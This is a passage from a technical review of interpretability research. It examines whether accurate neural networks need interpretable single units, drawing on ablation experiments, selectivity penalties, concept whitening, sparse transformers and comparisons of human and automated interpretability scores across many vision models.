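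Comparing selective units with random directions, however, is a weak test. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, propose a harder one that compares removing selective units with removing off-axis directions chosen for the same feature. If removing the chosen directions does more damage, the network relies more on mixtures of units than on single ones.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, ran a related test on recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their activations from each step into the next. Each network had 256 units and learned 11 simple tasks from neuroscience, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, an S-shaped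 function that runs from −1 to 1. Both kinds were more than 95% accurate on every task.

The aim was to find one part of the network whose removal disrupts only the first task and another whose removal disrupts only the second. Neuroscientists call this a double dissociation, and Saha and colleagues score it as follows:

index = (smaller of the two intended drops) − (larger of the two unintended drops)

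A negative result counts as 0. If removing part A lowers the score on task A by 60 points and on task B by 10, and removing part B lowers the score on task B by 50 points and on task A by 5, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

They chose the parts in three ways. First, they sorted the units by how much their activity varied during each task. Then they trained a rotation so that one group of rotated coordinates contained enough information for task A and another group enough for task B. Finally, they allowed any invertible linear map, which can stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it.

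| What they removed | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Groups of coordinates after a learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Groups of coordinates after a learned linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, groups of units were enough to separate the tasks. In the tanh network, removing units that seemed to belong to one task damaged the other so much that the index was zero, and searching for a better grouping of units raised it only to 0.08. The rotated coordinates still separated the tasks fairly well.

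The same method failed on tasks that share a computation, where the index never exceeded about 0.05, which suggests that a flexible map cannot separate just anything. Saha and colleagues also ran controls on another set of tanh networks, which judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. Learned linear maps reached an average index of 0.26 on these networks, compared with 0.001 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers.

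In these motion and colour networks, only maps that skew the space separated the two judgements; units and rotations did not. Removing the motion part reduced accuracy on motion from 87% to 51%, where guessing gives 50%, but reduced accuracy on colour only to 84%. A linear readout could also recover the strength of the motion fairly well from a single direction, yet removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Reading information from a direction therefore doesn't show that the network depends on that direction.

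These results imply that a network can have separate working parts without having separate units for them. Someone who inspected the tanh network unit by unit might wrongly conclude that it had no internal organisation. The results also qualify the idea that activation functions align features with units. Tanh and softplus both act on each unit separately, so both architectures have privileged axes, but only the softplus network used different units for these two tasks.

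The experiment shows that, in small networks on simple tasks, ordinary training doesn't always give separate functions their own units. It doesn't quite show that the tanh units are uninterpretable, because a unit that responds whenever the correct answer is "left" would serve both tasks and still be interpretable.

### What removing units can miss

A useful unit can look unimportant when removed if other units do the same job. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons in a language model that together handle the pattern of "an" followed by a vowel. With most other neurons in the same layers switched off, removing any one of the six barely changed the model's predictions. In another group, which copies text from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron increased the distortion of the predictions from 0.05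 to 7.37. Testing one neuron at a time would therefore reveal the critical neuron in the copying group but miss all six in the "an" group.

Leavitt and Morcos point to a well-known case that may be similar, a neuron that seems to track whether a product review is positive or negative. Other researchers removed it and found that the network still detected sentiment almost as well. Either the network had other sources for the same information or it had never relied much on this neuron, and we cannot tell which from the removal alone.

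Ablation can also make a unit seem to carry information when later layers only depend on its usual level of activation. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied 12 neurons in a small language model answering multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from *other* capital questions also did almost nothing. Their activations were nearly the same whatever the question, so they contributed a roughly constant amount that later layers depended on, and they showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city. Zeroing removes both a unit's information and its usual level, so an experiment needs this kind of replacement to separate the two effects.

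Even a perfect ablation experiment tests only a finished network. As Leavitt and Morcos put it, the training process "assumed that the neuron was present", so the other units were never trained to work without it. Removing the unit could therefore cause a large drop in accuracy even if another network could be equally accurate without ever developing it. Nor does a small drop show that the unit was useless during training.

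Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for a temporary role for class-selective units by removing units at successive points while training a 50-layer network on ImageNet. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data and fell over the next few. Removing the most selective units did more harm in that early period than later, most clearly in two of the three groups that make up these layers, while removing random units was about equally harmful throughout. At every point, however, removing random units from these layers did more harm than removing selective ones. Removing selective units was more harmful only in the last group of layers, where this held throughout training.

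Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the network is almost linear early in training, so later layers can use crude class signals from earlier ones as a shortcut. If so, many selective units in a trained network remain from a stage when they were more useful, and removing them after training would reveal little about whether the network could have learned without them. Testing that requires preventing selective units from forming during training.

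## Experiments that change how networks are trained

Researchers can test whether a network needs interpretable units to become accurate by training it in a way that discourages such units from forming. During training, the network can learn other ways to compute what those units would have computed. If it becomes as accurate as an ordinary network, then networks don't need to develop interpretable units during training to become accurate.

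The claim that accurate networks inevitably develop interpretable units is about ordinary training, so adding a special penalty against such units cannot refute it. A relevant test compares settings that engineers already use, such as different layer widths. If two ordinary training setups give similar accuracy but very different numbers of interpretable units, training for accuracy does not determine how interpretable the units become.

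In both cases, a drop in accuracy is harder to interpret than no drop, because a change in training can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to interpretability.

### Training against class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested the prerequisite claim by adding the class selectivity index to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = cross-entropy − α · (mean selectivity)

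Cross-entropy, the usual measure of a classifier's error, is low when the network gives the right class a high probability. Mean selectivity is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each convolutional layer, then over the layers, so that deep layers, which have more units, don't dominate. The number α determines whether training encourages or discourages selectivity, and how strongly. At α = −1, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, so training can reduce the loss by making units less selective. A positive α has the opposite effect. Leavitt and Morcos left out the output layer, whose units have to be selective for a class. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

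They used three networks: ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Mean selectivity after ordinary training | Mean selectivity with the penalty | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | From 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
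| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About 2 points lower |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About 1 point lower |

All three networks could lose most of their class selectivity with little or no loss of accuracy. Larger reductions did eventually lower accuracy more, and in ResNet18 it kept falling as mean selectivity dropped below about 0.10.

The two-point gain on Tiny ImageNet is weaker evidence that selective units do harm. Many kinds of penalty improve accuracy on new images by making it harder for a network to memorise its training images, and Tiny ImageNet has only 500 training images per class. CIFAR-10 has ten times as many per class, and the penalty did not improve accuracy there.

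Leavitt and Morcos also applied the penalty to only three layers at a time. Reducing selectivity in the first three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy and made little or no difference to ResNet20's. Reducing it in the last three layers lowered ResNet20's accuracy and improved ResNet18's by less than half a point, and only when the penalty was weak. Class selectivity therefore seems more useful near the output, where the network produces its classification.

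Increasing selectivity lowered ResNet18's accuracy even at the smallest positive α tested, 0.1, and its accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5. ResNet20 had lost 5 points of accuracy by α = 0.7.

One possible reason for the collapse in accuracy was that many of ResNet20's units had died, meaning they no longer activated for any image. A dead ReLU unit cannot recover, because small changes to its weights leave its output at zero. Leavitt and Morcos therefore repeated the experiment with a leaky ReLU, which lets a fraction of each negative value through. No units died, but accuracy still collapsed. At α = 0.7, most of the surviving units still responded to over 80% of the images, so they had not become selective by being inactive for almost all images.

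### Whether the selectivity moved elsewhere

A network could satisfy the penalty by rotating its class-selective directions away from the unit axes. It would then be a trained version of the rotated network in the mathematical argument and would count just as strongly against the claim that accurate networks need selective *units*. But it would leave open whether they need selective directions, so Leavitt and Morcos made two checks.

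They first compared whole layers using canonical correlation analysis, which looks for weighted sums of units in one network that correlate with weighted sums in another and finds no difference between a layer and a rotated or stretched copy of it. If the penalty had only rotated the representation, a penalised network should differ from an ordinary one about as much as two penalised networks with different random starting weights differ from each other. Except at the weakest setting in ResNet18, the differences from ordinary networks were larger, so the penalty had done more than rotate the axes. This check cannot show that the additional change involved selectivity.

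The second, more direct check was to search each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest average selectivity, then measure that selectivity on new images. It fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty had removed some selectivity from the representation altogether.

In the last two convolutional layers, however, the best achievable selectivity hardly changed. This makes sense because the readout that follows needs a direction for every class. If the units in those layers became less selective, as units did on average, the classes must have stayed about as easy to separate along other directions. So the experiment is good evidence that accurate networks can do without selective units, but not that they can do without selective directions near the output.

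A network could also lower a unit's index without making the unit any worse at separating the classes, by raising its activation by the same amount on every image. If a unit averages 3 on the class that activates it most and 1 on the others, adding 10 to every activation lowers its index from 0.5 to 2/24, or about 0.08. The next layer can subtract the 10.

An added constant probably doesn't explain the results. In the search for selective directions, Leavitt and Morcos subtracted each direction's lowest value before calculating the index, which removes any constant. They also measured precision, the share of a unit's top images that belong to its most common class. Adding a constant doesn't change which images are at the top, but the penalty also lowered precision.

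### Class selectivity is not interpretability

A unit can be easy to interpret without being very selective for one class, like the wheel detector described earlier. Zhou and colleagues drew a similar distinction in their 2018 ablation study, where units that matched a concept seemed to contribute to many classes. A penalty on class selectivity might therefore leave interpretable units intact, or even encourage units that detect parts shared by many classes.

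How serious this objection is depends on how far selectivity fell. An index of s means that a unit's average activation on the class that activates it most is (1 + s)/(1 − s) times its average on the other classes. The most accurate ResNet18 had an index of 0.22, which gives a ratio of about 1.6. Units that detect wheels, fur or grass could easily have an index that low, so the result on Tiny ImageNet is compatible with many interpretable units.

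At 0.01, the lowest figure in the table, the ratio is only about 1.02. A wheel detector could not have such a low index on CIFAR-10, where some classes are vehicles and others are animals, unless its activations included a large constant. Few units can be exceptions, because if the average index is 0.01, at most 2% of units can have an index of 0.5 or more, counting each layer equally. The remaining units could still respond to things about equally common in all ten classes, such as edges or certain colours. ResNet20 can therefore probably classify CIFAR-10 to within about two points of its usual accuracy with very few units that detect objects or their parts.

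Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing an accurate trained network without interpretable units. The evidence is still indirect, because Leavitt and Morcos didn't compare the units with named concepts. CIFAR-10 also has only ten classes, and object detectors may be more useful in a network that has to distinguish hundreds of kinds of places.

The distinction also matters for interpreting the results for positive α. Forcing every unit to favour one class rules out detectors for parts that classes share, such as wheels, which are both useful and interpretable. The collapse in accuracy therefore shows that too much class selectivity is harmful, but it is weak evidence of how much accuracy would be lost by making units match concepts.

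### Batch normalisation, dropout and width

Zhou and colleagues measured concepts directly in the journal version of Network Dissection. They trained several versions of AlexNet on the same 205 scene classes and counted the unique detectors in each. Three networks that differed only in their random starting weights all had an accuracy of about 50.0% and similar numbers of detectors. This supports a modest form of the claim that interpretable neurons are inevitable, which is that training reliably produces about the same number of them when only the starting weights vary.

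The network trained with batch normalisation had far fewer detectors than the others, though it scored slightly higher, at 50.5%. Batch normalisation subtracts each unit's average activation over a batch of images and divides by its standard deviation, then applies a scale and shift that the network learns. Engineers use it because it speeds up training.

This is probably the best evidence from ordinary training against a tight link between accuracy and interpretability. Batch normalisation is not intended to make units harder to interpret, but the network trained with it developed many fewer detectors and lost no accuracy. It still had some detectors, so the result does not rule out that every accurate network of this kind needs a few.

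Zhou and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation evens out the scales of the units, which makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. They did not test this explanation, and it is incomplete because batch normalisation and the ReLU that follows both treat each unit separately, so the unit axes remain different from other directions.

The effect of dropout, which switches off random units at each training step, depends on where it is applied. The standard AlexNet uses it in the fully connected layers near the output. Without it, accuracy fell to 49.2%, and the last convolutional layer, conv5, had fewer object detectors but more texture detectors.

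In the 2018 study, Zhou and colleagues also applied dropout to conv5 itself, switching off half of its units at each training step. The layer ended up with far fewer interpretable units, and accuracy was 2 points lower. With this dropout, a single unit that detects beds is missing half the time, but if five units each carry the evidence for a bed, all five are missing only one time in 32. Spreading the evidence across units therefore makes the network less vulnerable to dropout. After training, removing any one unit from conv5 did much less damage to the worst-affected class than it did without this dropout. Removing single units from the layer below did more damage, perhaps because some specialised units had formed there instead.

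The two-point loss in accuracy is weak evidence for the prerequisite claim. Interpretability fell too, but dropout also deprives the network of half a layer throughout training, which could lower accuracy whatever the units respond to. In that study, batch normalisation also reduced the class information in single units, and accuracy stayed about the same.

Widening the network increased the number of unique detectors. In the Network Dissection experiments, Zhou and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's conv5 layer from 256 to 768 units. The layer had many more unique detectors than in the standard network, but accuracy on 365 scene classes was about 0.5 points lower. When they also tripled the width of the layers below, except the first, accuracy was about 0.5 points higher than the standard network's, and there were again many more detectors.

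They had also removed AlexNet's large fully connected layers, so width may not be the only cause. Without those layers, conv5 feeds almost directly into the readout, and this might itself encourage more specialised units. A wider layer also has more chances to match each concept, but that cannot fully explain the result, since going on to 1,024 and then 2,048 units added few new concepts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that either AlexNet cannot separate any more concepts or no others would help it recognise places.

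### Rotating axes onto chosen concepts

The experiments described so far changed interpretability mostly as a side effect. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) tried to increase it deliberately by rotating a layer's representation, the same kind of change that had reduced interpretability in the work of Bau and colleagues.

Their method replaces one batch normalisation step in a network. It first whitens the layer's activations, transforming them so that every coordinate has mean zero and variance one and no two coordinates are correlated. Batch normalisation also standardises each coordinate but doesn't remove the correlations. Whitened activations stay white under any rotation, because their covariance matrix is the identity I, and QᵀIQ = I for every orthogonal Q. The method can therefore use any rotation, and it searches for one that aligns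 named concepts with particular axes.

To do this, someone has to supply example images of each concept, such as cropped pictures of beds. Training then alternates between two goals:

1. For most batches, hold Q fixed and adjust the network's weights to classify scenes, as usual.
2. After every 20 batches, hold the weights fixed and adjust Q so that images of beds have higher activations along the bed axis, images of airplanes along the airplane axis, and so on. The update keeps Q orthogonal.

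Chen and colleagues started from networks already trained on 365 scene classes and trained them for one more pass through the data. In each run they aligned three randomly chosen concepts, and averaged the results across runs and layers.

| Network | Original accuracy | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

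Accuracy therefore fell by at most 0.6 points, and two networks improved slightly, perhaps because of the extra training. In these networks a ReLU follows the whitening step, so the next layer cannot simply cancel the rotation. Brown and colleagues found that a random rotation in this position did lasting damage when they froze the rotated layer. Learning the rotation and letting the whole network adapt to it can evidently avoid this damage.

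To measure the gain, Chen and colleagues divided the similarity between a layer's representations of images of different concepts by the similarity for images of the same concept. The ratio averaged 0.94 in an ordinary ResNet18, so the representations of a bed and an airplane were almost as similar as those of two beds. The ratio was 0.35 with concept whitening, but 0.85 in a network trained instead with an extra penalty for misclassifying the concepts. Rotation doesn't change these similarities, so the improvement must come from the whitening and the retraining, and it doesn't show that any axis has a clear meaning.

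The better evidence for that is a test of how reliably each concept's axis ranks images of that concept above images of 79 other concepts. The axes generally did better than the best single unit of an ordinary network, even though Chen and colleagues picked that unit separately for each concept.

Aligning three or seven axes with chosen concepts leaves the hundreds of others in the layer unexplained. The label on an axis can also be misleading in early layers, which are too simple to recognise objects. When Chen and colleagues applied the method to the second layer, the top images on the airplane axis showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. They acknowledge that removing all correlations may be too strict, because some concepts, such as airplanes and sky, do occur together.

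### An activation function that favours single units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make neurons in language models more interpretable without choosing the concepts in advance. They changed the activation function inside the transformer's feed-forward blocks to

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and gives much larger shares to larger numbers. Multiplying each neuron's value by its share makes strongly active neurons suppress the others. For example, the input (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0).

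The function therefore penalises features that are spread over several neurons. For example, a feature could be represented on one neuron as (4, 0, 0, 0) or spread evenly over four as (2, 2, 2, 2). Both vectors have length 4. The function changes the first to about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), which keeps nearly all its length, and the second to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1.

On its own, the new function made neurons seem much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones that were 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm step after the function removed this penalty. At sizes up to 50 billion parameters, the adjusted models performed like ordinary ones within 5% of their size, and they trained less than 1% more slowly.

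Evaluators from the research team, who didn't know which model each neuron came from, spent a minute or two per neuron looking at the text that activated it most strongly. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one concept explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. They judged 60 neurons from each model, so the 64-layer difference is about five neurons and could easily be due to chance.

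The LayerNorm that restored performance may also have brought back the mixed features, which casts doubt on the smaller models' apparent large gain in interpretability without a loss of performance. It rescales the whole list of activations, so features that the activation function had shrunk can become large again. Elhage and colleagues examined a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", using about a thousand pieces of text that activated it to different degrees. After the LayerNorm, many more of the weak activations had nothing to do with either word. The researcher who sorted the examples knew which came from before the LayerNorm and which from after, but the difference was striking.

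The team later added a warning that they had become more pessimistic about their measure, which covers only strong activations. A model designed to make those activations easy to interpret can still represent other features in weak ones. The experiment shows that changing the activation function can make more neurons easy to label with almost no loss of performance, but it doesn't show that the neurons respond to fewer things overall.

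### Fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited the connections between neurons. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with no limit and tightened it gradually, until only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections cannot easily gather a concept from many places or spread one across them.

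The researchers measured interpretability by circuit size. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task while every other part was frozen at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same loss. The quotation-mark circuit used two neurons, one that detected an opening quotation mark and one that distinguished single marks from double ones, and one attention head that copied the result to the end of the string.

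Small circuits can still contain neurons that are hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues found that only some parts of their circuits kept the same meaning across all the training text. For more complex tasks, their models still spread concepts over several neurons that also had other functions, though much less than ordinary models do.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both for training and for use. Current hardware is poor at skipping individual zeros in a matrix, and the training method leaves many neurons dead, so part of the extra computation has little to do with interpretability. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and better predictions. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping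 models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

In a follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the remaining weights are interpretable one at a time. They deleted single weights and had a language model write a short rule for when each deletion mattered. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. By their strictest count, which requires a rule to hold up on ten new samples of text, 15% of the nonzero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues passed.

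Another pair of models can be compared more cleanly because both have the same architecture and were trained on the same simple stories. In the sparse model, 9.6% of nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5% in the ordinary one. This is a large improvement, but most of the weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short description.

### Fewer active neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited how many neurons can be active at once. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward block pass on their values, and the rest output zero, so the average neuron is active for about one token in a thousand.

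To score interpretability, a language model described what activates a neuron and then used the description to guess whether the neuron would respond to new pieces of text. Random guessing gives a score of 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per block | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Ordinary, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |

Extra width alone accounts for only a small part of the gain. The sparse model predicts text as well as the smaller ordinary one, but its interpretable neurons require a block eight times as wide. In principle, each block does only about four times as much arithmetic as one in the smaller model, because the sparse model calculates all 8,192 values to find the top eight but then uses the output weights of only those eight neurons.

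Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models of different widths and sparsities and fitted a formula to their losses:

loss ≈ 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

M is the ratio of the blocks' width to the residual stream's width, and K is the number of active neurons. Both exponents are small, but width matters more. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the blocks about 2.3 times as wide offsets that increase. It is unknown whether the trade-off between width and K would be the same for a large model trained on varied text, since children's stories involve far fewer concepts than text from the internet.

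They also trained an ordinary dense block to imitate one of the sparse blocks. Each neuron in the copy mixed the roles of about 150 original neurons. Training the copy to match the sparse block's outputs produced mixed neurons in place of interpretable ones, without any artificial rotation.

### Where the cost comes from

Concept whitening comes closest to making a network more interpretable without reducing its accuracy, but it covers only a handful of concepts and needs labelled examples of each. Softmax linear units with LayerNorm also improve interpretability with almost no loss of accuracy, though part of the improvement may be an artifact of how it was measured. Widening AlexNet throughout produced more detectors and slightly higher accuracy, but required a larger network.

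Some of the losses clearly come from the particular constraint rather than from interpretability itself. Dropout in conv5 lowered accuracy while making units less interpretable, so greater interpretability cannot explain that loss. Forcing units to be class-selective lowered accuracy because it excluded useful features that several classes share. Weight-sparse models need much of their extra computation because hardware and training methods suit dense matrices.

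The penalty for softmax linear units without LayerNorm is different because it disappeared when the model regained a way to mix features, as expected if superposition lets a network of fixed width store more than it could with one feature per neuron. The sparse transformer fits the same explanation, since it needed many more neurons to reach the same loss. Making *every* neuron interpretable therefore probably requires more neurons and computation, but a network with enough of both need not be less accurate.

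The prerequisite claim would lead us to expect the opposite of this kind of loss of accuracy. If accuracy depended on interpretable units, methods that produce more of them should tend to improve accuracy in a network of the same size, but none of these methods improved it by more than a fraction of a point.

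## Comparisons across many networks

The statistical versions of the two claims predict that, among the networks people actually build, the more accurate ones tend to have more interpretable units. Researchers have tested this by measuring many finished networks, since training experiments show only what a particular constraint does to accuracy. The results are correlations, so differences in size, design or training data could explain them. They also conflict, largely because researchers counted different things.

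### Detectors in five architectures

Bau and colleagues counted unique detectors in the last convolutional layer of four kinds of image classifier in 2017, and Zhou and colleagues later added a fifth. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This ranking is close to their order of accuracy. On the 365 scene classes, for example, AlexNet scores about 50%, VGG16 about 54% and DenseNet161 about 55%. The more accurate networks also have some unusually good detectors, such as ResNet and DenseNet units for buses and airplanes with an IoU above 0.25, more than six times the cutoff.

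This ranking supports a link between accuracy and interpretability, but the layers have very different widths. AlexNet's layer has 256 units, VGG16's has 512 and ResNet152's has 2,048, so ResNet152 has many more chances to match each concept. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG16 ranked first. They preferred the total because it measures how many different concepts a layer covers, but acknowledged it may favour large networks.

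Suppose a layer of 256 units has 64 unique detectors, and a layer of 2,048 has 205. The wide layer covers about three times as many concepts, but has only one unique detector for every ten units, compared with one for every four in the narrow layer. Someone looking for a lamp unit should prefer the wide layer, but someone who has to make sense of most of the units may prefer the narrow one.

Width probably doesn't explain the whole ranking, because widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer beyond 768 units added few new concepts. Depth may matter too. In the VGG16 that Bau and colleagues studied in 2020, the last convolutional layer had units for 51 object classes, while the layer two steps earlier had units for only 28. Both layers have 512 units and belong to the same network, so neither width nor training can account for the difference. But the five architectures differ in much more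 than depth, and the ranking cannot separate the effect of depth from the effects of those other differences.

Training data also affect the number of unique detectors. Networks trained on scenes had more of them than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, probably because recognising a scene often involves recognising several objects. Zhou and colleagues also took an AlexNet trained on scenes and continued its training on ImageNet. It became almost as accurate as an AlexNet trained on ImageNet from the start, while its number of object detectors slowly fell. A network can therefore get better at its current task while losing interpretable units. When an AlexNet trained on ImageNet was retrained on scenes, the number of detectors first fell and then rose, and a unit that had responded to white dogs came to respond to waterfalls.

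### Accuracy on new tasks

Networks trained on different tasks cannot be ranked by their accuracy on those tasks, so Bau and colleagues fitted a linear readout to each network's last convolutional layer and tested how well it recognised 40 kinds of human action, such as fishing or gardening. Networks with more object detectors generally did better. Zhou and colleagues found the same correlation on three other image collections, two of scenes and one of objects.

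The comparison included self-supervised networks, which learn without human labels from tasks whose answers are already in the data. Such tasks include restoring the colours of a grey photograph, reordering the shuffled pieces of a picture, and predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The network that learned to colour photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour.

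On all these tests, the supervised and self-supervised networks formed two separate clusters, which weakens the evidence because two clusters can produce a strong correlation by themselves. If supervised networks had about 60 object detectors each and self-supervised ones about 10, and human labels improved the features for a reason unrelated to detectors, the overall correlation would be high even if extra detectors made no difference within either group. The supervised group also included deeper architectures, while nearly all the self-supervised networks were versions of AlexNet.

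The most accurate network on the action test was a ResNet152 trained on ImageNet, although the same architecture trained on scenes had more object detectors. The ImageNet network also came first on some collections of object photographs. Bau and colleagues suggest that accuracy depends both on how many concepts a network has and on whether they suit the new task. This is plausible, but it means the number of detectors is a poor guide to accuracy unless someone already knows which concepts the task needs.

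### Interpretable units that go with mistakes

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) compared units within a single network and allowed more complicated descriptions than Network Dissection, joining concepts with "and", "or" and "not". Network Dissection labels one unit of a ResNet18 scene classifier "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Their description lists bullrings, pitches, tennis courts and several other sports grounds but excludes football fields, and raises the IoU to 0.17. Across the layer's 512 units, descriptions with up to ten concepts raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099.

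Mu and Andreas then measured the whole network's accuracy on the inputs that activate each unit. In the scene classifier, this accuracy tended to be higher for units with a higher IoU (correlation 0.31).

They repeated the analysis on a network for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Here the correlation was −0.60, so the network made more mistakes when its easily described units were active.

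The descriptions suggest why. One unit activates mainly when the first sentence contains the word "man" and the second does not, and it pushes the network towards answering "contradiction". Another activates when the two sentences share most of their words, and pushes towards "implies". These rules are easy to state and often give the right answer on the training data, but they ignore most of what the sentences mean. So if a short rule about words describes a unit well, the unit is likely to be a shortcut. Image concepts, such as "tower" or "water", are closer to what a scene classifier needs.

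The sign of the correlation thus depends on whether the available concepts suit the task. Neither result shows that a unit caused the accuracy or the mistakes. A unit for swimming pools might activate mostly on photographs that are easy to classify, and the network would do well on them even if it never used that unit. The comparison also doesn't directly test whether a more accurate *network* would have more such units.

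### Testing people on nine vision models

A list of concepts can miss units that people would understand. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) instead tested whether people could predict a unit's behaviour. Each participant saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images activates it more. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50%.

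The study covered 767 randomly chosen units, about 85 from each of nine models, and collected more than 130,000 answers. About 30 people judged each unit. The models allowed several comparisons:

| What differs | Models compared |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | From GoogLeNet (6.8 million) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Width and depth | GoogLeNet, ResNet50, WideResNet50, DenseNet201 |
| Basic design | ViT-B, a transformer for images, and ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network |
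| Training data | ResNet50 and ViT-B trained on about 1 million images, and CLIP versions of both trained on 400 million |
| Resistance to deliberately misleading images | An ordinary ResNet50 and one trained to be robust |

People scored about 80% on all nine models, and most of the differences were too small to be statistically significant. ConvNeXt and ViT did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which is almost a decade older. The models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% and had no visible relation to the scores. The larger models could reasonably have been expected to do better, because a model with more units has less need to store several features on one unit, and because earlier work had found that models trained on more images make decisions more like people's.

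Zimmermann and colleagues also replaced the example photographs with synthetic images, which a program had adjusted to activate the unit as strongly or weakly as possible. People did worse with these on every model, and their scores tended to be lower for more accurate models. The method for making the images may partly explain this, because researchers had developed it mainly on GoogLeNet, though Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted its most important settings for each model.

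Even the 80% depended on an easy test, in which the two new images came from the extremes of the unit's range. When the images came instead from the 99th percentile of activation and a similarly less extreme point at the bottom, scores dropped sharply for both retested models. With synthetic examples, they were close to chance. People had evidently learned something about each unit's strongest activations and much less about its other activations.

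The study makes a strong relation between accuracy and this kind of interpretability unlikely, but nine models are too few to rule out a weak one.

### Scoring 835 vision models automatically

Testing every unit of GoogLeNet with people would have cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that rates how similar two images look to a person. Write E₊ and E₋ for the example images that activate a unit strongly and weakly, and q₊ and q₋ for the two new images. The program's estimated chance of choosing correctly is

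Δ(q) = (average similarity of q to E₊) − (average similarity of q to E₋)

p = σ(α · [Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)])

σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and α is a constant fitted to a small sample of the human scores. Suppose q₊ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q₋ has 0.4 and 0.5. Then Δ is 0.3 for q₊ and −0.1 for q₋. The difference is 0.4, so p is above one half. If the two values of Δ were equal, p would be one half, the same as guessing. The unit's final score is the average of p over 20 pairs of new images.

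The program's scores correlated at 0.80 with the human scores for individual units. Because the human scores are noisy, even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the program to pick units that no one had tested, and people found the units with the highest predicted scores much easier to interpret than those with the lowest.

They then scored the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 image classifiers. More accurate classifiers had less interpretable units on average, with a correlation of about −0.5. Accuracy therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in average scores between models, which was modest, with averages from about 0.80 to 0.91. The models differed mainly in their worst units. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every model, but some models had a large group of units that scored little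 better than guessing.

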